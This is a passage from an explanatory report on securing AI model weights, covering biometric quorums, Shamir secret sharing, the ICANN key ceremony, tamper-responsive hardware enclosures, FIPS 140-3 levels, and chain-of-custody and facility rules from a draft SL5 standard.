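When the FNMRs are small, the second formula is close to simply adding them up. Here is an invented vault with a fingerprint reader, a palm-vein reader and a liveness check:

| Check | Accepts a living stranger | Rejects the custodian |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint | 0.01% | 3% |
| Palm veins | 0.1% | 2% |
| Liveness | 100% | 1% |
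| All three | 0.00001% (1 in 10 million) | 5.9% |

The liveness check doesn't stop this stranger, because the stranger is a live person, but it does increase rejections. Three custodians would all pass on the first try 83% of the time. If each could repeat the whole sequence once, and the tries were independent, that would rise to 99%, while a stranger's chance of passing would double to 1 in 5 million.

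The two results may not be independent, which can greatly raise the combined FMR. Suppose the software that collects them has a fault that makes it accept anybody once in 100,000 checks. The combined FMR is then about 1 in 100,000, a hundred times worse than the table's figure, and a better vein reader wouldn't improve it. An administrator who can change both templates creates a similar problem. Whatever the cause, the combined FMR can't be higher than the lowest individual FMR, here 0.01%.

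Dependence is harmless or even helpful for custodians, because a cold or dirty hand may fail both the fingerprint and the vein check, and those rejections then overlap. In this example, the combined FNMR must lie between 3%, the highest single rate, and 6%, the sum of all three.

The chances of passing each check multiply only if the vault requires all of them. If it accepts a password in place of a fingerprint, as the Verbatim drive did, the chances of getting in add up instead.

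### Splitting the key

Software can enforce a release rule such as "any three of five custodians" by counting approvals before it uses the key, but an attacker who controls that software can skip the count. Secret sharing removes the need for a count by dividing the key among the custodians so that reconstructing it requires at least three shares.

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. Like the fuzzy vault, it relies on the fact that a certain number of points determines a curve. For a 2-of-3 quorum, the curve is a straight line. The key is the line's height at x = 0, and each custodian gets a different point elsewhere on the line.

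The calculation takes place in a prime field, which means that numbers wrap around at a prime, as hours do on a clock. Take the prime 17, the key 11 and a randomly chosen slope of 5:

f(x) = 11 + 5x (mod 17)

- Custodian 1 gets f(1) = 16.
- Custodian 2 gets f(2) = 21, which wraps around to 4.
- Custodian 3 gets f(3) = 26, which wraps around to 9.

Suppose custodians 1 and 3 meet. The slope of their line is (9 − 16) ÷ (3 − 1), or −7 ÷ 2. On a 17-hour clock, −7 is the same as 10, so the slope is 10 ÷ 2 = 5. Going back one step from custodian 1's point gives 16 − 5 = 11, the key.

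Custodian 2 knows only that the line passes through 4 at x = 2. The key could be 0 with a slope of 2, or 1 with a slope of 10, and each of the other 15 possible keys fits exactly one slope. All 17 keys are equally likely, so the share reveals nothing about the key. Cutting the key in half would be much worse, since each holder would know 128 of its 256 bits.

A real vault would use a prime slightly larger than 2²⁵⁶. A quorum of three requires a parabola, and each additional custodian in the quorum raises the degree of the curve by one.

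Shamir's method doesn't detect cheating. If custodian 3 gives 10 instead of 9, the calculation produces a key of 2 with no sign of an error, so the vault needs a separate way to recognise the right key. The method also reassembles the whole key in one place at each opening, and whoever created the shares has seen it. It is safest to create the shares and reassemble the key inside a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-protected device that stores keys and uses them without revealing them. The custodians can carry their shares on smart cards that release them only to the HSM.

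### Choosing the quorum

A quorum has to be easy enough to assemble when the owner needs it, and hard enough for an attacker. If each custodian is available with probability p, independently of the others, the chances that enough of them are available are:

2-of-3: 3p²(1 − p) + p³

3-of-5: 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The numbers 3, 10 and 5 count the ways to choose who turns up. The same formulas give the chance that enough custodians are corrupt, with p as the chance that any one of them is:

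| Rule | Enough available (each 90%) | Enough corrupt (each 1%) | Enough corrupt (each 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One custodian | 90% | 1% | 5% |
| 2-of-2 | 81% | 0.01% | 0.25% |
| 2-of-3 | 97.2% | 0.03% | 0.73% |
| 3-of-5 | 99.1% | 0.001% | 0.12% |

On these assumptions, 3-of-5 is better than 2-of-3 in every column, but the owner has to vet, enrol and protect five people instead of three. The biometric checks reduce availability. With the 5.9% rejection rate from the earlier example, the chance that at least three of five custodians are both present and accepted on the first try is about 97%.

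Corrupt custodians can also refuse to open the vault. It takes two to keep it shut under a 2-of-3 rule and three under a 3-of-5 rule. The same numbers can open it, so the last two columns also give the chance that enough custodians are corrupt to keep it shut.

The probabilities of 1% and 5% are only illustrations, since nobody has good data on how often custodians turn corrupt. The table also assumes that custodians turn corrupt independently, which is doubtful. Colleagues on one team may share a grievance, and a recruiter who has planted one spy may have planted another. A 1 in 1,000 chance that somebody had planted a whole group would make the 3-of-5 figure of about 1 in 100,000 irrelevant. Choosing custodians from different departments, with different managers, makes the assumption more realistic. The table also leaves out the risk that an attacker coerces honest custodians.

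The draft SL5 standard requires at least two people. Thiergart and colleagues tell organisations to decide which actions need dual authorisation, especially those involving the protected models or their keys. For operations on weights, at least one of the two people must be a custodian with SenL-5 clearance, the highest of the standard's five levels of staff vetting. Part of the reason is that a private company can't vet its staff well enough to rule out a spy working for a capable state. Under the underlying NIST rule, organisations should also consider rotating the duty to make collusion harder, and think about emergencies in which waiting for a second person could be dangerous.

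The draft allows either "cryptographic split-knowledge mechanisms" or software that collects approvals from several people. Split knowledge is the safer choice for a vault, because an attacker who takes over approval software can forge the second approval but would still lack the second person's share of a split key. The two-person minimum also works best when more than two people can authorise an opening. The table gives an availability of 81% when there are only two such people and 97.2% when any two of three are enough.

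### The ICANN key ceremony

The internet's domain name system, which translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses, provides a public example of a quorum. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the system, uses a key to vouch for its top level, the root zone. APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020), an account by one of the participants, describes how this worked at the time.

Every three months, a small group met at one of two sites in the United States. One safe held a laptop and two HSMs, and another held deposit boxes with the smart cards that activated the HSMs. There were up to seven cards, and activating an HSM required at least three. Volunteers called trusted community representatives, who travelled from all over the world, had the keys to the boxes. A different person controlled access to each element.

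On 11 February 2020, the day before a ceremony in El Segundo, California, workers were replacing the safes' old locks when one lock failed and the safe wouldn't open. IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) says the fault posed no threat to the material inside. Three representatives agreed to stay for a few extra days. *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40* (Davies, 2020) mentions ICANN's complete replica site in Culpeper, Virginia, as a possible alternative.

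A certified locksmith then drilled through the safe, as its manufacturer recommends in such cases. APNIC says the organisers expected this to take a few hours, but it took two days. The group held the ceremony on the evening of 15 February. According to The Register (2020), the delay was the first in ten years.

The quorum couldn't prevent this delay because the representatives and their cards all depended on one lock. A vault's owner should look for similar single points of failure, such as having only one fingerprint reader or power supply. The delay did little harm because ICANN prepares its signatures well in advance, but a company that needs a key to restart a commercial service might have only hours to get it.

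Two months later, the pandemic made travel difficult for all seven representatives at once. If each were available 90% of the time, independently of the others, fewer than three would be available only about once in 5,700 ceremonies. Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020) reports that the ceremony planned for 23 April went ahead with a minimum of staff, who stood in for four representatives. The four had sent the staff their deposit-box keys. To avoid repeating this soon, the organisers prepared nine months of signatures instead of three.

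ICANN's staff had openly discussed the options in March, including drilling out the deposit boxes. On the mailing list, Myasoedov (2020) objected that using the cards without the representatives there would "shatter confidence" in the whole arrangement. The objection has some merit, because the HSM needed three cards and the staff had keys to four boxes, so they could have activated it for that ceremony without anyone from outside. But the representatives had handed over their keys voluntarily, and ICANN announced the change in advance.

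### Enrolment, replacement and recovery

A vault needs procedures for adding custodians, replacing them and recovering from disasters. Each is another way to get the key, so an attacker will look for the one with the weakest rule.

Enrolment is the most obvious weakness. If one administrator can enrol fingerprints and issue cards, that administrator can create three custodians and open a 3-of-5 vault alone. If each person has a 1% chance of being corrupt, as in the table, the risk that corrupt insiders can open the vault rises from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100. The vault should therefore require a full quorum of existing custodians for every change to its templates, cards, software or release rule. The secure chip should enforce this requirement, because templates in an ordinary database are open to the kind of tampering that the Windows researchers found.

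The first enrolment can't follow this rule, since there are no custodians yet. The owner can instead hold it as a ceremony, with witnesses from several departments and a video recording. The ceremony is also the right time to pair the sensor with the chip, because an attacker who substitutes a false sensor during pairing will share a secret with the chip from the start.

Replacing a custodian is harder than cancelling a card. In the example with the prime 17, the owner can keep the key 11, choose a new slope of 2, and issue the new shares 13, 15 and 0. If custodian 1 leaves and keeps the old share, 16, combining it with custodian 2's new share gives the wrong key, 0. But any two old shares still produce the real key. If a 3-of-5 vault replaces one custodian a year, then after three years the three former custodians could open the encrypted file without any current employee, provided they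 had all secretly kept copies of their old shares.

Smart cards that never show the share to its holder reduce this risk, and the owner should collect and destroy old cards. The only complete remedy is to encrypt the weights again with a new key and delete the old version, and this works only if no thief has already copied the old encrypted file.

Keys get lost, so the developer needs a way to recover them. Custodians may lose their cards, an HSM may break, or an enclosure that erases its keys on intrusion may do so after a false alarm. If every copy of the weights is encrypted with a lost key, the developer has to train the model again. A 3-of-5 rule still works after the loss of any two shares, but not after the destruction of an HSM that holds another necessary secret. The developer therefore needs a backup of that secret, preferably in a second HSM at another site with the same release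 rule.

Keeping two sealed envelopes in two executives' safes is simpler but riskier. If each executive has the same 1% chance of being corrupt, the probability that both are corrupt is 1 in 10,000. Adding this to the 3-of-5 vault's risk of about 1 in 100,000 makes the total about 11 times the vault's risk alone. The envelopes also bypass the fingerprint reader, the liveness check and the enclosure, and a burglar could open both safes without help from a corrupt executive.

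A delay makes recovery safer. After a request, the backup device could alert every custodian and wait 72 hours, during which any one of them could stop the process until a full quorum had met. A corrupt custodian could use this to delay a genuine recovery. For stored weights that nobody is running, a few lost days do much less harm than a stolen copy. A key that a commercial service depends on needs a faster route, which the owner can provide with a standby HSM that follows the normal rules.

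## The enclosure that detects tampering

An attacker who can't pass the identity checks can try to take the key out of the hardware with a drill, a probe and a soldering iron. The case around the hardware has to prevent this. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, 2021) separates three things a case can do. Tamper resistance makes the case slow and expensive to open, like a steel bank safe. Tamper evidence shows an inspector afterwards that somebody opened it. Tamper response uses sensors to detect the attack as it happens and a circuit that then destroys the key.

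Physical resistance only delays an attacker. *Can't Touch This* (Götte and Scheuermann, 2022) cites a 1973 lecture in which Boak claimed that even the best safes withstand only several minutes of brute force by an expert. Steel hasn't become much harder since. A few minutes may be enough if guards are close by, but a thief who carries the safe away can work on it for months.

### Seals

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses tamper-evident seals to monitor nuclear material. One type is a metal cap with random scratches and blobs of solder. According to Götte and Scheuermann, inspectors record the pattern before they attach the seal, and a laboratory later compares the returned seal with that record. A forger would have to reproduce the scratches exactly.

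Most seals are much easier to defeat. A team led by Roger Johnston, first at Los Alamos National Laboratory and later at Argonne, tested 244 designs, from simple plastic loops to electronic devices. Defeating a seal meant opening it and then resealing or replacing it without leaving signs that the usual inspection would catch. By Johnston's figures, one practised person with low-tech tools needed 1.4 minutes on average, and half the designs took 43 seconds or less. The tools cost $78 on average. These times exclude preparation, which averaged only a couple of hours.

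Johnston put much of the blame on inspectors who didn't know what to look for. He also proposed "anti-evidence" seals, which hold a secret number and erase it when somebody opens them. A forger can't restore the erased number the way they could repair a broken strap.

A seal is more useful before a vault holds a key than after. If a new HSM arrives with a broken seal, the owner can send it back, and whoever broke it has gained nothing because the device doesn't hold a key yet. Once the key is inside, a broken seal means a thief may already have copied the key.

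### Inside a reacting enclosure

For decades, IBM has sold tamper-responsive cryptographic coprocessors, which are plug-in cards that store keys and do calculations with them. Götte and Scheuermann use an early model, the IBM 4758, as their example of the standard construction, which they think has changed little in the past two decades.

The main barrier is a mesh, a flexible foil carrying fine conductive lines. The manufacturer wraps it around the circuit board and embeds it in epoxy resin so that nobody can peel it off intact. A monitoring circuit constantly checks the lines for breaks, short circuits, and changes in resistance. A drill bit will usually cut a line or short two together.

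Other sensors cover attacks that leave the mesh alone:

- Temperature: memory chips keep their contents for longer after losing power if they are very cold, so a thief might freeze the card before cutting into it.
- Radiation: X-rays can interfere with the erasure of some memory.
- Voltage: a brief dip or spike in the power supply can make a chip skip an instruction, such as the one that checks a signature.
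- Light: the inside of a sealed case is dark, so any light means that somebody has made a hole.
- Movement: a motion sensor can detect somebody unbolting the device or carrying it off, though it may also react to a clumsy cleaner.

A battery keeps the monitor running when someone unplugs the card. Without it, a thief could cut the power and then open the case without being detected. If the battery fails too, the device has to treat this as an attack because, as Staat and colleagues point out, someone could have altered the monitor while it was off.

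The last step is zeroisation, which means erasing the key. The key sits in memory that needs constant power, and when a sensor triggers the alarm, the monitor overwrites the key, cuts the power to that memory, or does both. The encrypted weights can stay where they are. Overwriting the 32-byte key takes a tiny fraction of a second, while overwriting a terabyte of weights at one gigabyte per second would take about 17 minutes.

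After the monitor detects tampering, the erasing circuit still has to finish its job before an attacker can destroy it. Götte and Scheuermann describe an attacker who does this with a large hammer or a gun. The designer can make the circuit tough enough to finish erasing, or make the memory so brittle that it always breaks before the circuit does.

### The four levels of FIPS 140-3

FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for devices that store and use cryptographic keys. NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019) lists 11 areas that it covers, of which physical security is one. It has four levels. The table combines a summary of the previous version, FIPS 140-2, by the HSM maker Utimaco (2021) with the changes that AMD's *Physical Security* describes:

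| Level | Physical protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade equipment |
| 2 | Locks, or seals and coatings that show tampering |
| 3 | Detection and erasure when somebody opens a cover or door; individually numbered seals where the device has seals; protection against abnormal temperature and voltage, or rigorous testing under them |
| 4 | Detection and erasure around the whole enclosure; active protection against abnormal temperature and voltage, and against deliberately induced faults |

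The gap between Levels 3 and 4 matters most for a vault. Staat and colleagues compare two devices certified under FIPS 140-2. Amazon's key-management HSM, at Level 3, has a hard metal case with a removable cover and a switch that triggers erasure. IBM's 4767 card, at Level 4, has a mesh around it and sensors for voltage and temperature. A thief who drilled through the side of a case might never trip a cover switch, but would have to get through the mesh.

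Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, counted only four products at the top level, sold by IBM and Private Machines. They knew of no public break of these devices but thought it unclear how well they would withstand an attack by a state. A certificate shows that a laboratory checked a product against a list of requirements, so it doesn't correspond to a level on RAND's scale of attackers.

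Buyers should also check which version of the standard a certificate refers to. NIST scheduled the remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates to move to a historical list after 21 September 2026, the last day agencies could use those products in new systems. FIPS 140-3 draws on the 2012 edition of an international standard that has since changed, and ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025) is the third edition.

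### Ways past the mesh

Götte and Scheuermann describe three physical attacks on an HSM. An attacker can go through the mesh, go around it, or disable the circuit that monitors it.

Going through means using a probe thinner than the gap between two lines, or patiently exposing some lines and bridging them with wire so that a patch of mesh no longer matters. Suppose the mesh measures 100 by 100 millimetres and the attacker bridges a patch of 5 by 5:

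change in resistance ≈ (5 × 5) ÷ (100 × 100) = 0.25%

The monitor would have to detect a change of 0.25%. If the lines are copper, their resistance also rises by about 0.4% for each degree of warming, so one degree of warming changes it more than the hole does. A monitor sensitive enough to detect the hole has to correct for temperature to avoid repeated false alarms.

In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2008), Saar Drimer, Steven Murdoch and Ross Anderson of the University of Cambridge bypassed the tamper protection on two models of card payment terminal that were common in British shops and had passed security evaluations. Both had sensors to protect the bank's keys. The Ingenico i3300 had a compartment at the back that gave access to the circuit board, and a bent paperclip was enough to tap the line between the customer's card and the processor. On the Dione Xtreme, they drilled a 0.8-millimetre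 hole and pushed a four-centimetre needle through it into a connector. Either tap revealed the card details and the PIN, which many British cards of the time received unencrypted.

These attacks could succeed even when the sensors in both terminals were working, because the valuable data travelled outside the area the sensors protected. A vault has the same fault if custodians' key shares or fingerprint readings reach the HSM over an unprotected cable.

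An attacker can bypass the enclosure by exploiting the device's software. In 2001, Mike Bond and Richard Clayton, also at Cambridge, extracted keys from an IBM 4758 without touching the mesh, by sending its standard software an unexpected sequence of permitted commands.

### Envelopes without batteries

The battery in the standard design ages, adds weight, and has to last through months of shipping and storage. B-TREPID, a design by Vincent Immler and colleagues, needs no battery because it derives the key from the enclosure.

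The envelope contains a fine mesh of electrodes. Each pair of electrodes has a capacitance (a capacity to hold charge) that varies slightly and unpredictably because of tiny manufacturing differences. When the device starts up, a circuit checks the mesh for breaks and short circuits, measures the capacitances, and calculates a key from them. Engineers call a component that produces a secret this way a physically unclonable function (PUF). The measurements vary a little each time, so deriving the key requires error correction, as it does with a fingerprint. The device then uses the key to decrypt its software and data.

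If somebody drills through the envelope while the power is off, the capacitances change and the next start-up produces the wrong key. The device doesn't store the key while it is off, so it doesn't need to erase anything. In follow-up work, the team built covers from standard flexible circuit board and tested 115 of them, aiming for protection comparable to Level 3.

This approach is weaker once the device is running. Petrie and Aarne note that deriving the key may take seconds, while an active sensor can respond in closer to a millisecond. The key also passes through wires and memory cells that an attacker might probe, so a running device still needs an alarm. Götte and Scheuermann write that the design covers only a limited board area and component height, and that the measuring circuit is expensive. The envelope can also wear out, and if its capacitances drift too far for the error correction,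 the key is lost even without an attack.

### Radio inside the case

Wrapping a whole server in mesh is difficult, so Staat and colleagues tried filling the case with radio waves instead. One antenna transmits, the waves bounce off the metal walls and the components, and another antenna receives the mixture of echoes. A needle pushed into the case changes the echoes slightly.

The system measures the strength of the signal at 500 frequencies between 2 and 9 gigahertz and compares each value with a reference taken when the case was known to be intact. With H for the new strength and H₀ for the reference, the difference at one frequency is:

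d = 1 − 2HH₀ ÷ (H² + H₀²)

If the two are equal, d is 0. If one is twice the other, d is 0.2, and if one is ten times the other, d is about 0.8. Because d depends on the ratio, the same proportional change counts equally whether the signal at that frequency is weak or strong. The system averages d over all the frequencies and triggers an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold.

To test this, Staat and colleagues drilled a grid of holes in the lids of two cases and had a robot lower needles through them. In an empty metal box, the system detected a needle 0.1 millimetres thick once it was 16 millimetres inside. They then tested a working Dell server for ten days, with its fans running and its processors switching between idle and full load. For this test, the robot lowered a needle one millimetre thick to a depth of 40 millimetres. The system detected it at 114 to 116 of 117 holes with a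 laboratory instrument, and at 90 to 108 (77% to 92%) with radio chips costing less than $5 each.

These rates overstate the protection. The lid had 170 usable holes, and the researchers left out most of the others because components shielded that region from the antennas. The system also detects almost nothing close to the walls, so an attacker who came up from under the server's main board might escape detection. The needles were all metal, and Staat and colleagues suggest a plastic one carrying a very thin wire would be harder to detect.

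The researchers reported no false alarms in ten days, but this result was guaranteed because they chose a threshold that none of the normal readings from that period would exceed. Even if they had fixed the threshold in advance, ten days without a false alarm would be compatible with a true rate of one every three or four days, and a vault needs to go years without one.

*Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) extends the idea with a panel that can change how it reflects radio waves.

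### A mesh that spins

Götte and Scheuermann wanted a hardware security module (HSM) that a university workshop could build without special foil. Their inertial HSM keeps the computer still and spins a coarse, cheap mesh around it. An attacker would have to tamper with the mesh while it moves or stop it first.

A sensor on the spinning part measures the outward acceleration, which depends on the speed of rotation ω (in radians per second) and the distance r from the axis:

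a = ω²r

At 1,000 revolutions per minute, the centripetal acceleration ten centimetres from the axis is about 1,100 metres per second squared, more than 100 times the force of gravity. Slowing the mesh to half speed cuts the reading to a quarter, a change that even a cheap sensor can detect. Ordinary disturbances are far too weak to interfere with the measurement, since the ground acceleration in Japan's 2011 earthquake reached about 0.3 times gravity.

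A person can't rotate with the mesh either, since humans tolerate only about 20 times normal gravity for a few seconds. A robot could, but to keep a tool over the same five-millimetre patch for ten seconds, it would have to match the mesh's speed to within 0.048 revolutions per minute. It would also have to solder delicately while spinning.

The prototype exceeded 1,000 revolutions per minute when its builders clamped it to a workbench. Its mesh and sensor worked, but it had room for only one or two credit-card-sized computers. It also had a weak spot where the shaft passes through the mesh, because the mesh hardly moves there. The inventors themselves estimate that a robot attack is infeasible, but nobody seems to have tried one.

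### Locks inside nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the best-known precedent for a valuable device that disables itself. A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock inside the weapon that keeps it from arming until someone enters the right code. In 1962, President Kennedy ordered PALs for American weapons stationed with NATO allies in Europe, where foreign troops or thieves might get hold of one.

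Early PALs were electromechanical combination locks with a few digits. Later ones take six or 12 digits and lock up after a limited number of wrong tries. A six-digit code has a million possible values, so a thief with ten tries would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of guessing it. Designers bury the lock deep in the weapon, among essential parts, so that removing the lock ruins the weapon. Some weapons also have a separate system that lets their guards wreck essential components without causing a nuclear explosion. The details are secret, and public accounts rely partly on inference.

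A good lock still needs a good code. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, claimed that the Air Force had for years set the launch codes of its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force has denied it. (The lock in question was in the launch system and was not strictly a PAL.)

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes something similar for AI chips. Each chip would contain thousands of small security blocks spread among its ordinary circuits, and each block would control a simple operation that the chip needs, such as routing data. The block issues a random number, and an outside authority signs a licence for that number. A valid licence adds to the block's allowance, each operation uses some of it, and the block stops working when the allowance runs out. One block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would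 take up about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100, which has 80 billion. To unlock a stolen chip, a thief would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them.

The proposed off-switch is only a design on paper, and it protects chips, whereas a vault protects weights. It would make a stolen chip useless, but someone who had copied the weights could still run them on other chips. The comparison between PALs and vaults has the same limit, because a PAL protects a bomb, which can't be copied as weights can.

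### The cost of a false alarm

The owner of a tamper-responsive enclosure has to choose a threshold for its alarm, as with a fingerprint reader. A more sensitive alarm misses fewer attacks but goes off more often for harmless reasons. A custodian whom the fingerprint reader wrongly rejects can try again, but a false tamper alarm erases the key, and without a backup the model is lost too.

If a false alarm has a 1% chance of happening in a given year, the expected loss is $780,000 a year for a model that cost $78 million to train, the reported figure for GPT-4. This excludes the months needed to retrain the model. Fires and floods add to the risk, since HSMs don't survive those either.

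Backup HSMs at other sites, which Götte and Scheuermann describe as the traditional solution, also give a thief more targets. Suppose a thief also has a 0.1% chance per year of getting the key out of any one device, and that all these events are independent:

| Devices holding the key | All erase it in the same year | A thief gets it from at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.2% |
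| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.3% |

The second device cuts the risk of loss a hundredfold and doubles the risk of theft. The third hardly helps, because by then a shared cause, such as a faulty software update or a bad batch of batteries, is more likely than separate accidents to wipe out every copy. Two devices therefore seem about right on these invented numbers, provided the second is as well protected as the first. Splitting the backup key among custodians reduces the added risk of theft.

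A second copy also lets the owner use a more sensitive alarm, because a false alarm then means a few days' work instead of the loss of a model.

Some erasures are avoidable. A weak battery or a slowly rising temperature usually gives some warning, and Götte and Scheuermann suggest that the device then copy its secrets to a waiting spare and delete its own. The spare must prove its identity first, or an attacker could fake a fault and have the secrets sent to them.

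A rival or an angry employee who can't steal the weights can also drill a hole in the case to make the enclosure erase the key. A more sensitive enclosure makes this easier, so it needs guards to keep people from touching it.

### Why AI accelerators are harder to enclose

An enclosure around only the key leaves the weights exposed once they are loaded on accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models. In principle, the owner could also enclose the accelerators and their connections to memory. Petrie and Aarne examine this option in a proposal for hardware that lets AI developers prove how they are using their chips.

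Heat is the most obvious problem. A layer of material around a chip makes it hotter by an amount that depends on the layer's thermal resistance:

temperature rise = power × thermal resistance

Götte and Scheuermann calculate that five millimetres of heat-conducting epoxy over a five-centimetre square has a thermal resistance of about 2 degrees per watt. A chip that can run 60 degrees hotter than the air can therefore use only 30 watts, which is plenty for a card that stores keys. Nvidia's B200 accelerator gives off up to 1,200 watts, so under the same layer it would melt long before it reached the 2,400 degrees above air temperature needed to shed that heat.

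The heat therefore has to leave through an opening or a much better conductor. For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest blowing the air through metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path for a probe, and using radio sensing to detect changes in the foam's shape. For liquid cooling, the coolant could circulate in a closed loop inside the enclosure and pass its heat to a second loop outside. A simpler option is to put the protective layer between the chip and its cooling plate, but the layer then has to be very thin and conduct heat very well. None of these enclosures exists as a tested product.

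Size and maintenance pull in opposite directions. An enclosure around a single chip has little surface to attack, but its designer has to fit it to that exact chip. One around a whole rack is easier to design, but a thief who gets through it reaches every accelerator inside, and some of them will need repair. If each accelerator had a 5% chance of failing in a year, the chance of at least one failure in a rack of 72 would be:

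1 − 0.95⁷² ≈ 97.5%

Technicians would have to open the enclosure nearly every year to replace broken accelerators, and each opening gives an attacker a chance to install something. The alternative is to build in spare accelerators and leave the broken ones in place. This works better when all the chips connect through central switches, as in Nvidia's NVL72 rack, than in Google's grid layout, where one dead chip disrupts routes between other chips.

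The right response to tampering also depends on the goal. Erasing the keys and data is enough to prevent theft of the weights, and each enclosure can send a regular all-clear signal so that staff investigate if it stops. Petrie and Aarne also want to stop an owner from breaking a promise about future use, which requires the enclosure to destroy the chip. They suggest a burst of high voltage from capacitors, or a reactive powder on the chip's surface that burns it out. A false alarm would then destroy an accelerator, which is expensive but replaceable.

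Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in protection would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of design to displace older chips in frontier AI work. They therefore favour enclosures that fit around existing hardware. They judge that state attackers can probably defeat even the best current enclosures, but can't say at what cost per device.

For now, a vault's owner can buy a Level 4 enclosure for the key but not for the machines that run the model. Petrie and Aarne mention the extreme case of treating the entire data centre as the enclosure. Nobody can wrap a building in mesh, so its walls, doors and guards would have to take the mesh's place.

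## Guarding the room, the people and the moves

A guarded room protects a vault only while the vault is inside it. The hardware passes through a factory, a warehouse and a delivery van before it arrives, and it eventually leaves for repair or scrap. An attacker who can't get past the guards can wait for it at any of these points.

The usual defence is a chain of custody, a record of who held an item, where and when. At each handover, both people check the serial number and the seals, then sign. The record shows when somebody could have had access to the item, but it doesn't prevent theft. If nobody can account for a night that a new HSM spent in a depot, the owner should send the HSM back.

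### From purchase to destruction

A careful owner might arrange the stages like this:

| Stage | Custody record | People present | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Order, supplier's name, serial numbers | The supplier's staff only | Build in a flaw or sell a counterfeit |
| Delivery | Seal numbers, times, signatures | Couriers and warehouse staff | Swap the device or implant a part |
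| Installation | Signed checklist, software versions, video | Two custodians and a technician | Connect a false sensor |
| Daily access | Door log and the vault's release log | Two custodians | Copy a key or decrypted weights |
| Repair | Serial numbers of parts removed and fitted | Two custodians and a technician | Implant a part or take a drive away |
| Transport | Route, seal numbers, signatures at both ends | Two couriers | Steal or copy a drive |
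| Destruction | Serial numbers, witnesses' signatures | Two custodians and a contractor | Keep the drive and shred another |

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues covers suppliers as well as buildings. It requires developers to keep an inventory of suppliers, use lists of approved manufacturers, buy from more than one supplier where feasible, and hold subcontractors to the same terms as the main contractor. Developers must also inspect critical hardware before its first use and periodically afterwards, with methods such as X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests.

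The draft also tells developers to test a sample of their AI chips before accepting them. Sampling is good at catching a fault that affects the whole batch, but it will probably miss a single doctored chip. If 1,000 chips arrive and the developer tests 50, the sample has a 5% chance of including the doctored one. A vault's owner, who needs only two or three HSMs, could order four, pick one at random and take it apart. That might reveal tampering with all four, but if only one was altered, the owner has a 25% chance of picking it.

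Delivery gives an attacker time alone with the device. In 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published a US National Security Agency document describing how the agency intercepted shipments of network equipment, installed implants and sent the packages on. Cisco later said that it shipped some customers' equipment to unrelated addresses so that an interceptor wouldn't know who it was for. A vault's owner can ask for the same, and can also choose an HSM that leaves the factory with a secret identity key and its tamper sensors switched on. If the device fails its identity check on arrival, somebody has swapped it or opened it.

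Technicians who install or repair equipment bring a laptop and spare parts into the room. The owner should supply the laptop instead and record every part. Suppliers often want a failed drive back under warranty, but the owner should pay to keep it.

The most useful check on daily access is for someone who isn't a custodian to compare the vault's own log with the door log. Every release in the vault's log should match a door record of two people entering.

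The SL5 draft caps how much data can leave the protected area over a network and requires anything larger to go on encrypted physical media, so carrying weights between sites may become routine. *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (Keating, 2026), as quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, describes an early case. In May 2025, an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos, the US nuclear weapons laboratory, with armed security and the weights of the o3 model in locked metal briefcases. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirms that o3 runs on its Venado supercomputer, which is on a classified network.

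Armed guards make robbery harder, and encryption can make whatever is stolen nearly useless. The safest method is for the HSM at the destination to create a pair of keys and send out only the public one, which can encrypt but not decrypt. The sender uses it to encrypt the key to the weights. Neither the couriers nor anyone who robs them can then read what they carry. The sender has to confirm that the public key came from the destination, because an attacker who substituted their own could read everything.

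### Discarded drives

Old drives are an easy way to steal data because nobody guards them any more. In 2022, the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined the bank Morgan Stanley $35 million over its handling of customer data. The bank had hired a moving company to dispose of thousands of drives and servers, although the company had no experience of destroying data. The movers sold them, and some turned up on an internet auction site with customers' data still on them.

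A developer that encrypts weights from the start can make the weights on a drive unreadable by erasing the key, as long as no other copy of the key survives. Overwriting is less reliable on solid-state drives, which keep spare areas that ordinary commands can't reach. For the most sensitive data, the owner should also shred the drive. The US government's standard for shredding solid-state drives is particles of two millimetres or less, since a larger fragment might contain an intact memory chip.

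Two custodians should watch the shredding and read out each serial number. The owner can then check that the number of drives bought equals the number in use, in storage and destroyed combined. Without this check, a missing drive might go unnoticed for years.

### The room

For buildings, the SL5 draft borrows from ICD 705, the US rules for rooms where intelligence staff handle their most closely held secrets. Thiergart and colleagues call such a room a Red Zone. Any machine with a network path to the protected models must be in one.

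The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, including around pipes and air ducts. The draft bans windows except where safety codes require them, and any windows must stay shut and block light and radio signals. The walls must also meet one of two US soundproofing grades. At the lower grade, someone outside may faintly hear loud speech but can't understand it. At the higher grade, even brass music is faint or inaudible.

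Every entrance is a vestibule with two interlocking doors, the second of which opens only after the first has closed. People inside prove their identity with at least two factors, which could be a card and a fingerprint, and sensors check that nobody has followed them in.

Shielding deals with the radio noise and power fluctuations that computers give off. The room has radio shielding and its own power conditioning, and the racks that process protected models have a second shield, which must weaken signals by 100 decibels between one kilohertz and ten gigahertz:

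power ratio = 10^(100 ÷ 10) = 10¹⁰

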